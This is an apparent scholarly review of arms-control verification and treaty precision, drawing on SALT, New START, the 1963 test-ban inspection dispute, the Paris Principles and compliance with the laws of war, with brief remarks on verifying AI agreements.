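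Nuclear technology shows why we need to rate how hard military use is to detect separately from how much inspection reveals about other military activities. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so observing it from outside is not enough to tell which it is doing. Yet many states let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their plants, because a civilian reactor reveals little about an army or air force. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only those of the nuclear industry.

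Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group the "dead zone". Space technology moved into it around 1970, as satellites and spacecraft took on many more military and commercial tasks. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. Two later attempts at a ban also failed. Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too. Daley sees the same trade-off in proposals to monitor the computing power used to train it.

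The two studies disagree about why the superpowers failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but limited them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space launch facilities by 1962, but could not distinguish the space programme from the missile programme while both used the same rockets and pads. It could do so once the Soviet Union put its missiles in silos. Satellites improved and the missiles moved into silos in the same few years, so it is hard to tell from the history how much each change contributed.

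The dataset has some weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe made the ratings themselves, the high and low categories are crude, and more than half the episodes fall in one group. The dead zone also contains an exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans an entire class of weapons but has no standing system to check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because the lack of verification has made it a flawed agreement. It fits better with the narrower conclusion that states can still sign agreements about such technologies but can rarely verify them. Technology is also only part of the reason, since Daley notes that disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls helped to defeat a verification protocol for the convention.

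### Counting something else

Negotiators can reduce the need for inspections by choosing to limit a proxy measure, something countable that stands in for what matters but is too hard to observe. According to Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, past nuclear treaties were mainly meant to prevent a surprise attack that would destroy the other side's forces. The treaties therefore mainly counted the missiles, submarines and bombers that could deliver a weapon. Negotiators dealt with the warheads only indirectly, through agreed counting rules. The 1972 interim agreement on offensive arms, known as SALT I, stopped the construction of new launchers for land-based long-range missiles, which each side could check with satellites alone.

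Later treaties came closer to counting warheads, which required more access. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) had a 74-page inspection protocol. The 2002 Moscow Treaty set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads but contained no verification provisions of its own. The two governments expected to use those of START I.

New START combined direct counting with a proxy. For missiles, the treaty limited the actual number of warheads on board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). Each side could make 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Overview*, ten were "Type One" inspections of sites with deployed weapons, where inspectors could check the declared number of warheads on a missile. The other eight were "Type Two" inspections of sites without deployed weapons.

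New START counted each bomber as one warhead, which both governments knew was inaccurate. A country with 60 bombers that could each carry ten weapons would add 60 to its total instead of 600. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* objected that, because of this rule, the treaty might not reduce the number of operationally deployed warheads at all.

The objection is right about the headline figure, but an accurate rule would have been harder to check. Bombers on an airfield are easy to count, but counting the weapons available to them would probably have meant letting inspectors into storage sites that also held other warheads. The error also mattered less for the treaty's main purpose, since weapons in storage are of little use in a surprise attack. Because the rule was written down, each side knew in advance how far the count might be from the truth. However, either side could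 build more bomber weapons without raising its total.

In September 2025 Russia offered to keep New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, but without verification. Donald Trump said the idea sounded good, but the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that the United States never responded. Twelve days after the treaty expired in February 2026, a senior State Department official told reporters he knew of no informal agreement to keep the limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

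Under the Russian offer, the limits would all have been equally precise, but some would have been harder to check than others. Each side could still have monitored the ceilings on launchers fairly well, because satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, so the ceiling of 1,550 warheads would have depended much more on trust.

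### Three inspections or seven

Even when rivals have agreed on a clear term and a method of inspection, they have to decide how much inspection is enough. By early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to ban all nuclear tests and allow some on-site inspections. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year. The Western governments had originally asked for about twenty and now wanted seven.

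A simple calculation shows why experts could not settle the number. Suppose instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose at random which ones to visit.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of one secret test | Chance of visiting at least one site if there were five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 28% |
| 7 | 14% | 55% |
| 20 | 40% | 93% |

Three inspections might satisfy a government that worried only about a long series of tests and thought even a modest risk of exposure would deter its rival, while a government that feared a single important test might reject even twenty. Good intelligence about which tremors were suspicious would improve the chances of detecting a test, but governments would still have to judge how much risk to accept. Daley describes the real figures as political judgements rather than technical findings. Kennedy administration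 officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

In April 1963 John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections a year "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), suggested a quota covering several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly than an annual one. A newspaper report at the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the Western offer at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. The letter also described a deadlock over procedure, in which Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and the details later, while the Western leaders would not agree on a number until they knew how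 the inspections would work.

The three governments never agreed on the number of yearly inspections, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests. Soviet fear of espionage was certainly part of the problem, but the security trade-off cannot be the whole explanation, because it is hard to see why three visits a year would have been safe and seven too dangerous. Hard bargaining of the kind Fearon describes probably contributed too.

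Domestic opponents of an agreement can also use technical uncertainty to raise the standard. Daley, drawing on work by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, gives an example from the test-ban debate. A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on the geology and on how well the country could hide the digging. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the conditions that would make cheating easiest, while supporters emphasised the practical difficulties.

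### Which agreements include monitoring

Two collections of treaties show how common verification has been. For *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She included any written agreement in which current or potential adversaries accepted limits on weapons, deployments or the use of force, or took steps to prevent accidental war. The list also covers terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles.

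Vaynman argues that the amount of monitoring depends on how a state's view of its rival has changed. States that confidently expect restraint from each other can manage without a formal agreement. If a new leader or public unrest makes one of them less predictable, they may hedge by signing an agreement with light reporting requirements. States that confidently expect cheating sign no agreement, but this can change if political upheaval lowers a government's estimate of the chance that its rival would cheat from, say, 90 to 60 per cent. The government still expects cheating, but an agreement may now be worth the risk if inspections are intrusive enough. Uncertainty can therefore lead to either light or heavy monitoring, depending on what the two sides previously believed about each other.

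She introduces the argument with the INF Treaty. In late 1986 Soviet advisers were trying to work out what Ronald Reagan's political troubles at home meant for his policy. In September 1987 American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Coe and Vaynman attribute the treaty to the safer inspection plan. The two accounts are compatible, because doubt about the other side's intentions may have made an agreement worth attempting, while the new plan made it safe enough to sign.

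If Vaynman is right, heavily monitored agreements are mostly between states that recently expected each other to cheat. These agreements might break down more often than lightly monitored ones even if the monitoring worked well.

The second collection is a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, a working group there classified the contents of agreements made since 1817, and released the data in 2024 and an expanded version in 2025. At a two-day research event in April 2026, a small team used the database to sort 128 agreements by their strongest form of oversight. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues report four levels: independent verification, self-reporting, consultation and no oversight. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the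 agreements, had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

The categories are rough. Wan and colleagues list the SALT agreements among the achievements of independent inspection, but Mayhew and colleagues report that the two sides were to verify them only with national technical means. An agreement without oversight provisions may also be easy to check from outside. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no verification provisions because American officials were confident that their own intelligence would detect a violation.

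## Does precise wording change what states do?

Most treaties are fairly precise. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series, where states register their treaties. She rated the average agreement "somewhat precise", but only 2 per cent of the economic agreements use very or somewhat vague language, compared with almost 40 per cent of the human rights agreements (chapter *(Im)precision and reservations*).

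Koremenos explains the difference by the number of states involved and by what she calls the cooperation problem, the obstacle that keeps states from reaching an agreement that would benefit them all, such as fear that others will cheat or disagreement about who should gain most. She rejects the conclusion that governments do not take human rights treaties seriously. A larger group has more diverse preferences, and vague wording allows more of its members to sign. By this reasoning, two rivals should be able to write more exact terms than 150 states could, and their fear of cheating gives them a reason to do so. New START fits this pattern, but the Basic Principles of 1972, which also had only two parties, do not.

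The sample contains only registered treaties and leaves out political texts such as the Helsinki Final Act. Rivals often put their broadest promises in these texts, so vague wording is probably more common in their agreements than in the sample.

Rivals also have a reason to avoid exact and binding terms. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (Kreps, 2018) describes a conundrum in nuclear cooperation, where the fear that others will cheat favours a more legalized agreement, but a state that signs one risks constraining itself. Each rival would like exact limits on the other side and loose limits on itself, but a treaty normally applies the same words to both. A state that fears being constrained can seek vague wording, but it can also keep the numbers exact and make the text non-binding, or insist on a short duration and easy withdrawal.

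### How researchers measure precision

The simplest method is hand coding, where someone reads each agreement and rates it for precision. A reader can consider context, but two readers may disagree. Abbott and colleagues described the European Union as highly precise, while Hooghe and colleagues (2019) called it an organisation of "studied imprecision".

Treaty length is easier to measure than precision, but it is an imperfect proxy. Longer treaties usually define more terms and procedures, yet the 2002 Moscow Treaty set an exact range for warheads in five short articles, and a long treaty can consist mostly of exhortation. Some researchers search for numerical targets instead. They would find New START's ceilings but miss a rule such as "no gas", which is exact without a number.

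A newer method uses a dictionary of 54 vague words, made up of seven that scholars often cite as imprecise ("appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate") and their synonyms. An agreement's score is the share of its sentences that contain at least one of these words, so anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer.

The scores can be odd, though. The founding treaties of 76 international organisations average 9.3 per cent. The declaration that founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, a short text with general aims such as regional peace and stability, scores zero. The Helsinki Final Act scores highest, at 23.4 per cent, although Abbott and colleagues rated its precision "high".

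The dictionary also leaves out phrases such as "good faith", so it would miss the weakness in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The promise to "always exercise restraint" would probably count as precise too. The count for the 76 organisations excludes annexes and protocols, where arms control treaties put most of their counting and inspection rules. No measure of wording can show whether a rival can observe the conduct a rule describes.

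Given those limits, the 76 treaties provide only a partial test of two ideas. Vague wording has no clear relationship with the number of founding members. This counts somewhat against Koremenos's explanation, although the sample is small. Vague wording is more common where states delegate more authority to the organisation, which fits Bradley and Kelley's observation about precision and third-party delegation.

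### Do states only promise what is easy?

Even a perfect measure of precision would not show how it affects what states do, because states choose their wording with their plans in mind. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, point out that negotiators tend to use flexible language for provisions that governments expect to find difficult. States might then comply more often with precise terms simply because those terms require less of them.

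Comparing how often states keep precise and flexible commitments can be misleading. Suppose states make 60 easy commitments and 40 hard ones, and keep 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones, whatever the wording. If they use precise terms mainly for the easy commitments and flexible terms mainly for the hard ones, they will keep a larger share of the precise commitments even though the wording has no effect.

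| Wording | Easy commitments | Hard commitments | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 50 | 10 | 80% |
| Vague | 10 | 30 | 45% |

Precise commitments do much better in this table, although wording has no effect at all.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that compliance with treaties in general is high largely because many require little more than states would have done anyway. They concluded that high compliance is weak evidence that a treaty has changed what states do, and that more demanding commitments need stronger enforcement.

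Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states usually intend to keep their treaties, and that ambiguous language is one of the main reasons they fail to. Two governments may sincerely disagree about what a term requires. If such disagreements often cause breaches, clearer wording should prevent some of them even if enforcement stays the same.

Both views predict that precise treaties will have better compliance records, so comparing those records cannot show which view is right. Precision could also make compliance worse. Goldstein and Martin (2000) argued that when trade terms are exact, domestic industries can see in advance which of them will lose and press their governments not to comply. To separate these effects, researchers need a case in which negotiators did not match the wording to the difficulty of the task.

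### An accident of drafting

Linos and Pegram found such a case in the Paris Principles, which set out how states should design national human rights institutions. These are independent public bodies that protect rights, for example by investigating abuses or reviewing draft laws. In 1991 the United Nations held a three-day workshop on these institutions in Paris. Fifty people from 35 countries attended, and only a few represented governments. Hardly anyone expected the meeting to produce a text.

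Four participants, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, nevertheless drafted one behind the scenes. It appeared on the last day, and the meeting adopted it without debate. Two years later the UN General Assembly endorsed it, unchanged and without a vote. States therefore had almost no chance to weaken the provisions they disliked. The resolution addresses every state and none has to ratify it, so Linos and Pegram also avoided the problem that states choose which treaties to join.

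They listed 22 safeguards that can make an institution more independent or powerful. The Principles recommend eight of them firmly, mostly with the word "shall", and nine flexibly, mostly with "may". The Principles omit the other five.

The drafters' ignorance explains much of this sorting. They knew about human rights commissions like those in France and Australia, but not about the ombudsmen common in Latin America, who investigate individual complaints. An assistant to the Australian commissioner recalled that "we literally did not know that the Spanish Defensor del Pueblo existed". As a result, the drafters tended to describe features typical of ombudsmen in flexible terms or leave them out.

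Linos and Pegram also checked whether the drafters had reserved firm wording for easy or trivial safeguards, and found no evidence that they had. Institutions founded before the workshop had, on average, 63 per cent of the safeguards that later received firm wording and 64 per cent of those that received flexible wording. According to the minutes, the two groups were about equally controversial. In a later survey, experts rated them equally difficult to implement and considered the firm ones slightly more important.

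Firm wording made a large difference. In institutions founded after the workshop, the estimated probability that a state adopted a safeguard was 55 per cent if the Principles omitted it and 74 per cent if they recommended it firmly. The corresponding figures were 60 and 73 per cent in democracies, and 42 and 81 per cent in authoritarian states. Recommending a safeguard flexibly had no more effect than omitting it.

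Comparing institutions from before and after the workshop gives a more troubling result.

| Wording and type of state | Probability of adoption before the workshop | Probability of adoption after it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, democracies | 65% | 76% |
| Firm, authoritarian states | 65% | 81% |
| Flexible, democracies | 65% | 64% |
| Flexible, authoritarian states | 64% | 44% |

Authoritarian states became less likely to adopt the safeguards that the Principles recommended in flexible terms. Linos and Pegram suggest that these governments wanted credit for meeting an international standard without creating a strong watchdog, so they adopted the safeguards stated in firm terms and fewer of the rest. This result is less reliable than the comparison within the later institutions, because it compares different countries and includes only 30 authoritarian states. But the fall from 64 to 44 per cent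 is large, and it is statistically the clearest change in the table.

Chile illustrates how a government can use flexible wording. Almost every other country in Latin America has a human rights institution that can hear individual complaints, but Chile created one in 2009 that cannot. A government minister defended the omission by arguing that the Principles did not make this power indispensable. Chile was a democracy by then, although conservative politicians still feared that a strong institution would reopen the issue of the Pinochet dictatorship's crimes. The government did adopt several firmly worded safeguards that were rare in the region, such as civil society representation.

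The study is the best available evidence that wording changes what states do, but it tests more than precision. Linos and Pegram count a term as flexible if it is vague, optional or conditional, and many of the flexible terms were optional. A state that declines to do something it "may" do is not exploiting unclear wording. Some firm terms were also fairly vague. In a summary for Good Authority, Linos and Pegram's example of a strong recommendation is that institutions "shall" have as broad a mandate as possible. The results are therefore better evidence of the effect of requiring a task, rather than making it optional, than of the effect of wording it precisely.

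The states in the study were also not rivals limiting each other's power. Anyone can check an institution's safeguards by reading its founding law, but a missile's warheads are hidden. Linos and Pegram suspect that firm terms spread partly because a network of human rights institutions gave "A" grades to members that adopted all of them. Rivals have no common grader, though domestic opinion might provide some of the same pressure in a democracy, since an experiment by Wallace (2013) found that precise language can influence the American public.

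Linos and Pegram expect effects at least as large in other fields, because human rights commitments lack the reciprocity that supports a truce or an arms limit. This seems reasonable for terms that a rival can check. Their finding about authoritarian states may also apply in other fields. They suggest that a state with many hostile neighbours might carry out the firm parts of an arms agreement and do less on the rest. New START's rule of counting each bomber as one warhead left room for similar behaviour.

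Firm language can reduce participation. Linos and Pegram found tentative signs that China, Iran and Pakistan might have created institutions sooner if the Principles had been more flexible.

### Wars and territorial disputes

The laws of war apply between rivals when neither can appeal to a higher authority. Morrow (2007) argues in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* that treaties can still restrain them by creating publicly accepted limits, which each side enforces by responding to the other's violations. The evidence comes from *Replication data for: Compliance with the Laws of War*, Morrow and Jo's dataset on the interstate wars of the twentieth century. They rated each side's conduct towards each enemy on nine issues, including chemical weapons, prisoners of war and the treatment of civilians.

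Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, reports full compliance in 41 per cent of the 947 cases with direct evidence, high compliance in 32 per cent, low compliance in 21 per cent and non-compliance in 6 per cent. Enemies tended to comply to similar degrees, and in more than 90 per cent of the paired cases they were no more than one level apart on this scale. Once one side had broken a rule, there was almost a five-sixths chance that the other would break it within five days.

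This looks like the enforcement by reciprocity in the repeated game, though a violation that follows another is not always a deliberate response to it. Where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, reciprocal responses were 28 to 162 per cent stronger than in other cases. On issues where individual soldiers have few opportunities to commit violations, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of cases if both had ratified and in 37 per cent if neither had.

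The evidence on legal clarity is inconclusive. Morrow expected clear violations to provoke stronger responses than disputed ones, since a clear rule helps each side recognise a deliberate breach. The statistics support this only where the two sides had not both ratified the treaty. Where both had, clarity made no difference, but that comparison includes only ten violations in clear legal dispute. Morrow still concludes in the same draft that warring parties respond more strongly to clear violations.

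Ratified treaties may reduce disputes over what counts as a breach. When violations occurred, they were clear in 84 per cent of cases where both sides had ratified, but in fewer than half of the cases where neither had. Under the earlier model, this should make it less likely that only one side sees a violation. It does not mean that clearer law led to fewer violations.

Clear wording also fails to prevent false alarms caused by soldiers who disobey orders. If a soldier kills a prisoner against orders, the enemy may not know whether to blame the government. Soldiers cannot use chemical weapons, however, unless their commanders supply them. Morrow found that compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians, with a gap of about one level on the four-level scale. No other factor Morrow examined had a larger effect than what the rule covered. Rivals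 may therefore do better to limit things that only a central authority can order than to regulate the behaviour of individual soldiers, even if both sets of rules are equally exact.

Selection may explain part of these results, because states choose whether to ratify. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied better than those that had not, but they may have ratified only what they already intended to observe. Non-democracies that attached reservations (formal statements excluding or modifying parts of a treaty) committed slightly more violations than those that did not. This also suggests that states reveal their plans when they join. Selection is a weaker explanation for the effect of ratification by both sides, because a state cannot control whether a future enemy ratifies.

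Territorial disputes provide a different test, because much of the relevant law exists before the two sides start to bargain. In *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?*, Huth, Croco and Appel (2011) studied disputes from 1945 to 2000. They argue that law creates a focal point when its principles are unambiguous and clearly favour one side, and they found consistent evidence that this helps leaders to settle. In *Bringing Law to the Table*, Huth, Croco and Appel (2013) examined all the negotiated settlements in the same period and found that states with a strong legal advantage were more likely to obtain favourable terms.

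Clear law may thus ease the bargaining problem that Fearon identified, because an existing rule can partly settle in advance who gives up what. The selection problem is also smaller here, because the parties usually did not write the rules to suit their plans for the dispute. However, these studies do not separate clarity from a legal advantage for one side. A clear principle that favoured neither side might not help. Rivals negotiating limits on a new weapon also seldom have an established principle to rely on.

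*Law and the Use of Force in World Politics* (Huth, Croco and Appel, 2012) examines military force in territorial disputes. According to a published summary of its findings, clear law can help keep the peace before violence begins but can make escalation more likely once fighting has started. A government that is sure of its legal claim may be less willing to stop fighting.

### Precise terms without legal force

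The Paris Principles are not binding, yet governments followed their firm terms closely. Rivals have also kept to exact limits that had little or no legal force. In June 1979 Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on strategic arms. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the United States never ratified the treaty. International law generally requires a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose, but this duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to ratify.

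SALT II capped long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at a total of 2,400, which would have fallen to 2,250 by the end of 1981. It also limited the combined number of launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles to 1,320. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but as president he announced in 1982 that the United States would do nothing to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

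This informal arrangement had some effect. In 1985 Reagan decided to dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over a SALT II ceiling. In May 1986 he announced that the treaty would no longer guide American decisions, citing Soviet violations such as encrypting missile test data. That November the United States exceeded the 1,320 ceiling by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. Exact terms had helped restrain both sides for about seven years without ratification, and everyone could tell when the United States stopped observing them.

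But the overall ceiling required little of the United States. By the treaty's count, it had 2,283 launchers and bombers in 1979 and could have reached 2,250 by scrapping some of the bombers it kept in storage. The Soviet Union had 2,504 and would have had to remove about 250, but it never did. Because the treaty had not entered into force, Moscow could argue that the reductions were not yet due. Legal force seems to have mattered most for the term that required a real sacrifice, which is roughly what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would predict.

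The withdrawals of 1991 went further than SALT II, although they were even less formal. On 27 September George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two leaders signed no treaty on these pledges and arranged no inspections. Both promised to withdraw or destroy all weapons of certain types, so the pledges were fairly precise although they contained few numbers. A promise that covers every weapon of a type also sets the kind of conspicuous limit that Schelling thought rivals could recognise without negotiating.

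Both governments carried out large withdrawals within about a year. The wording probably did not cause them. The failed coup in Moscow that August had made Bush worry about who would control Soviet weapons as the country broke apart, and Gorbachev had his own reasons to bring them under central control. The American weapons in Europe had also lost most of their purpose when the Cold War ended. The precise pledges probably helped each side see what the other was offering and respond quickly, but each already wanted much of what it promised.

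American officials later came to doubt that Russia had destroyed all the warheads it had promised to. The pledge was clear enough, but the United States could not settle the question because it had no right to inspect Russian storage sites.

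## What happens when rivals sign vague terms?

American doubts about Russia's 1991 pledges were about facts. When a term is vague, two governments can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether either has violated the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union had several disputes of this kind after 1972, some over terms that both sides knew were unclear when they signed.

### Reasons to leave a term vague

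The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal set out the usual explanation in 2000. They argued that states often prefer agreements that are less precise, are less binding or don't delegate authority to a third party, partly because negotiators bargain harder and longer over terms that will bind them exactly. Such terms also require governments to give up more sovereignty, which matters most in sensitive areas like defence. When states cannot predict how a problem will develop, an exact rule may turn out badly for them, while a loose one gives them room to learn. Loose terms also help states of unequal power to compromise, since the weaker state gets some protection and the stronger one keeps much of its freedom to act.

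For Abbott and Snidal, a soft agreement is sometimes a step towards a harder one but often the better choice in itself. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, use the same definitions but are less optimistic, and two of their points apply to rivals. They argue that hard and soft commitments support each other only when states have little conflict over who should gain most. Where that conflict is sharp, they expect states to use one kind of commitment to undermine the other. They also note that without a third party to interpret a term, a state can defend its conduct in legal language more easily and with less damage to its reputation.

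Diplomats call deliberately vague wording "constructive ambiguity". Brookings' *When Ambiguity Is Destructive* traces the technique to Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state. In a podcast summarised by the Nixon Foundation, the negotiation scholar James Sebenius describes it as wording that lets people proceed as they would like when they cannot say so openly, often because of domestic politics.

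Troitskiy argues in *When is 'Enough' Enough?* that ambiguity can help negotiators finish a deal. His cases are the 1990 talks about NATO's future, the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine and the Iran nuclear deal. But the parties to a finished deal may disagree about what they agreed to. Russia and Western governments still dispute what Western leaders promised in 1990 about NATO's expansion. Russia and Ukraine never agreed on the order in which to carry out the Minsk terms, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

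Disputes over vague terms tend to start when two governments sign the same phrase but each interprets it to suit its own plans. One of them then acts in a way that its own interpretation allows but the other's does not. The other accuses it of a breach, and nobody has the authority to decide which of them is right.

### "Unilateral advantage"

The Basic Principles of 1972 went through all these steps in less than four years. In February 1973 Georgy Arbatov, the leading Soviet specialist on the United States, interpreted their clause against seeking "unilateral advantage" as a rejection of American military superiority. In *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, he contrasted the clause with the American "dogma" that the United States had to deal with its rival from "positions of strength".

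American officials and commentators applied the Principles to competition in other countries. According to Hirschfeld (2012), Americans debated in the mid-1970s how to reconcile Soviet or Cuban behaviour in southern Africa with the promise to "do everything in their power" to prevent conflicts that would increase tensions.

The full text of the *Basic Principles of Relations* (1972), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, gives support to both readings. The sentence after the one on unilateral advantage favours Arbatov, since it bases peaceful relations on "the principle of equality" in security. The promise about conflicts, in the next paragraph, favours the Americans. The first principle commits both sides to "peaceful coexistence", a Soviet expression that in Soviet doctrine left Moscow free to support revolutionary movements abroad.

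Kissinger had also privately given the Soviet leaders reason for their reading. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from April 1972, he told Brezhnev that the United States had once felt it had to negotiate from superior strength but now approached the Soviet Union with "no pretense of a position of strength". He also said of any agreement between them, "You must want to keep it."

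The dispute reached a crisis over Angola, where three movements fought for power as Portugal withdrew in 1975. The Soviet Union armed one of them and Cuba sent troops to support it, while the United States secretly funded its opponents. When Kissinger visited Moscow in January 1976, a reporter asked whether the talks would cover Angola. Brezhnev replied, "Angola is not my country", and Kissinger insisted that they would discuss it, according to another Office of the Historian transcript. Two months later, The Press' *Blow to detente* (1976) reported Kissinger's view that détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers, could not survive any more episodes like Angola.

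Soviet commentators rejected the charge. In 1978 one complained that the American president was trying to forbid the Soviet Union to support national liberation movements in Africa, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente*.

Under the American reading, American conduct would also have violated the terms. According to the Nixon Foundation's summary, the Nixon administration aimed from the start to reduce Soviet influence in the Middle East, and the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours gave Washington the chance to become the main mediator there. It is hard to see why Soviet gains in Angola would count as a unilateral advantage but these American gains would not.

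In June 1973 the two governments repeated the phrase almost word for word in a text on further arms talks, published in the United Nations treaty series, but neither tried to define it. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* concludes that the Basic Principles put appearance before substance and were bound to disappoint. That is a fair judgement of the text, but the two powers would probably have competed in Angola without the Principles. They mainly gave each side a reason to regard the other's ordinary competition as bad faith.

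### "Heavy" missiles

The interim agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed at the same summit, SALT I, was much more exact, but it left one important term, "heavy," undefined. Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light intercontinental missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing its older missiles with ones like the SS-9, then the largest in the Soviet arsenal.

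The two delegations could not agree on what "heavy" meant, so on the day of signing the American delegation announced its own definition. The statement, reproduced with the treaty text in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), defined a heavy missile as one with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile in service on either side. The Americans added that they expected the Soviet side to "give due account" to this view.

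The same negotiators put a number on a similar phrase that same day. They had agreed that neither side would "significantly" increase the dimensions of its missile silos. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, stated that this meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this was the Soviet understanding too. The limit on missiles had no agreed number, only an imprecise term used by the American side.

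Even the number for silos was incomplete, because "dimensions" could mean depth, diameter or both.

| Increase of 15 per cent in | Increase in the silo's volume |
|---|---|
| Depth only | 15% |
| Diameter only | 32% |
| Depth and diameter | 52% |

SALT II, signed in 1979, removed this doubt by limiting the increase in volume to 32 per cent.

The Soviet Union soon began putting a new missile, the SS-19, into modified silos built for the SS-11, its main light missile. The SS-19 was considerably larger and could carry several times the payload. It was heavy by the American definition, but the Soviet Union had refused to accept that definition and treated the missile as light. The United States raised the issue in the two governments' consultative commission in 1975, but in 1978 the State Department told Congress that the SS-19 had not violated the agreement.

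Some Americans thought the Soviets had planned this. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that the ambiguities in SALT I came from Soviet strategic interests rather than accident or misunderstanding. That may be true of the Soviet motive, but the Soviet delegation had not hidden its position. American officials signed knowing the two sides had no common definition, presumably because they preferred an incomplete agreement to none.

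Unilateral statements did not help the Soviet Union either. Its delegation claimed a right to more missile submarines if America's NATO allies increased theirs, but the United States did not accept the claim. A state can tell its rival how it interprets an agreement, but doing so does not commit the rival to that interpretation.

The two governments took years to agree on what "heavy" meant. An American paper on the draft treaty of November 1975, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still listed the definition as unresolved. *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the American Presidency Project's text of SALT II, defines a missile as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight (the weight it can deliver) exceeds that of the heaviest light missile either side had deployed by the date of signing.

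By then the heaviest light missile was the SS-19. The vague term had led to a precise one, as Abbott and Snidal would expect, but only after the Soviet Union built the weapon the Americans had hoped to prevent. A state that can deploy weapons before a term is defined may end up setting the definition.

### Data that "impedes verification"

SALT I also banned deliberate concealment that would "impede verification" by the other side's satellites and sensors. This wording led to a dispute in 1973, when Soviet officials complained about shelters that covered American missile silos during construction. The Americans said the shelters only kept out the weather, though they later made them smaller. New START avoided this argument by explicitly exempting such shelters.

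A more serious dispute concerned telemetry, the data a missile sends to its engineers during a test flight. The other side can intercept these signals and use them to estimate the missile's size and performance. SALT II allowed each side to encode its telemetry except where doing so "impedes verification" of compliance with the treaty.

Some of the treaty's most exact limits depended on this loose rule. Each side could test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. A modified version of an old missile counted as new if it differed by more than 5 per cent in features such as length, launch-weight or throw-weight. When the Soviet Union tested the SS-25 in the 1980s, it called the missile a permitted modernisation of the SS-13. The United States said it was a second new type and complained that Soviet encoding made the facts harder to check.

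Soviet officials said they encoded only data that the Americans did not need for verification, and asked the United States which signals it was missing. American officials refused to answer because doing so would have revealed what they could intercept and how well they understood it. Security concerns, which also limit inspections, therefore limited how far the two sides could argue over the wording.

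The negotiators had avoided this difficulty elsewhere in SALT II by counting launchers by type. Under an agreed statement published by the Federation of American Scientists, if either side had developed and tested a launcher for intercontinental missiles, every launcher of that type counted as an intercontinental missile launcher, so neither side had to prove what a particular launcher was for. START I later took a similarly simple approach to telemetry by banning encoding on nearly all test flights and requiring each side to hand over its recordings.

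### One treaty, two American readings

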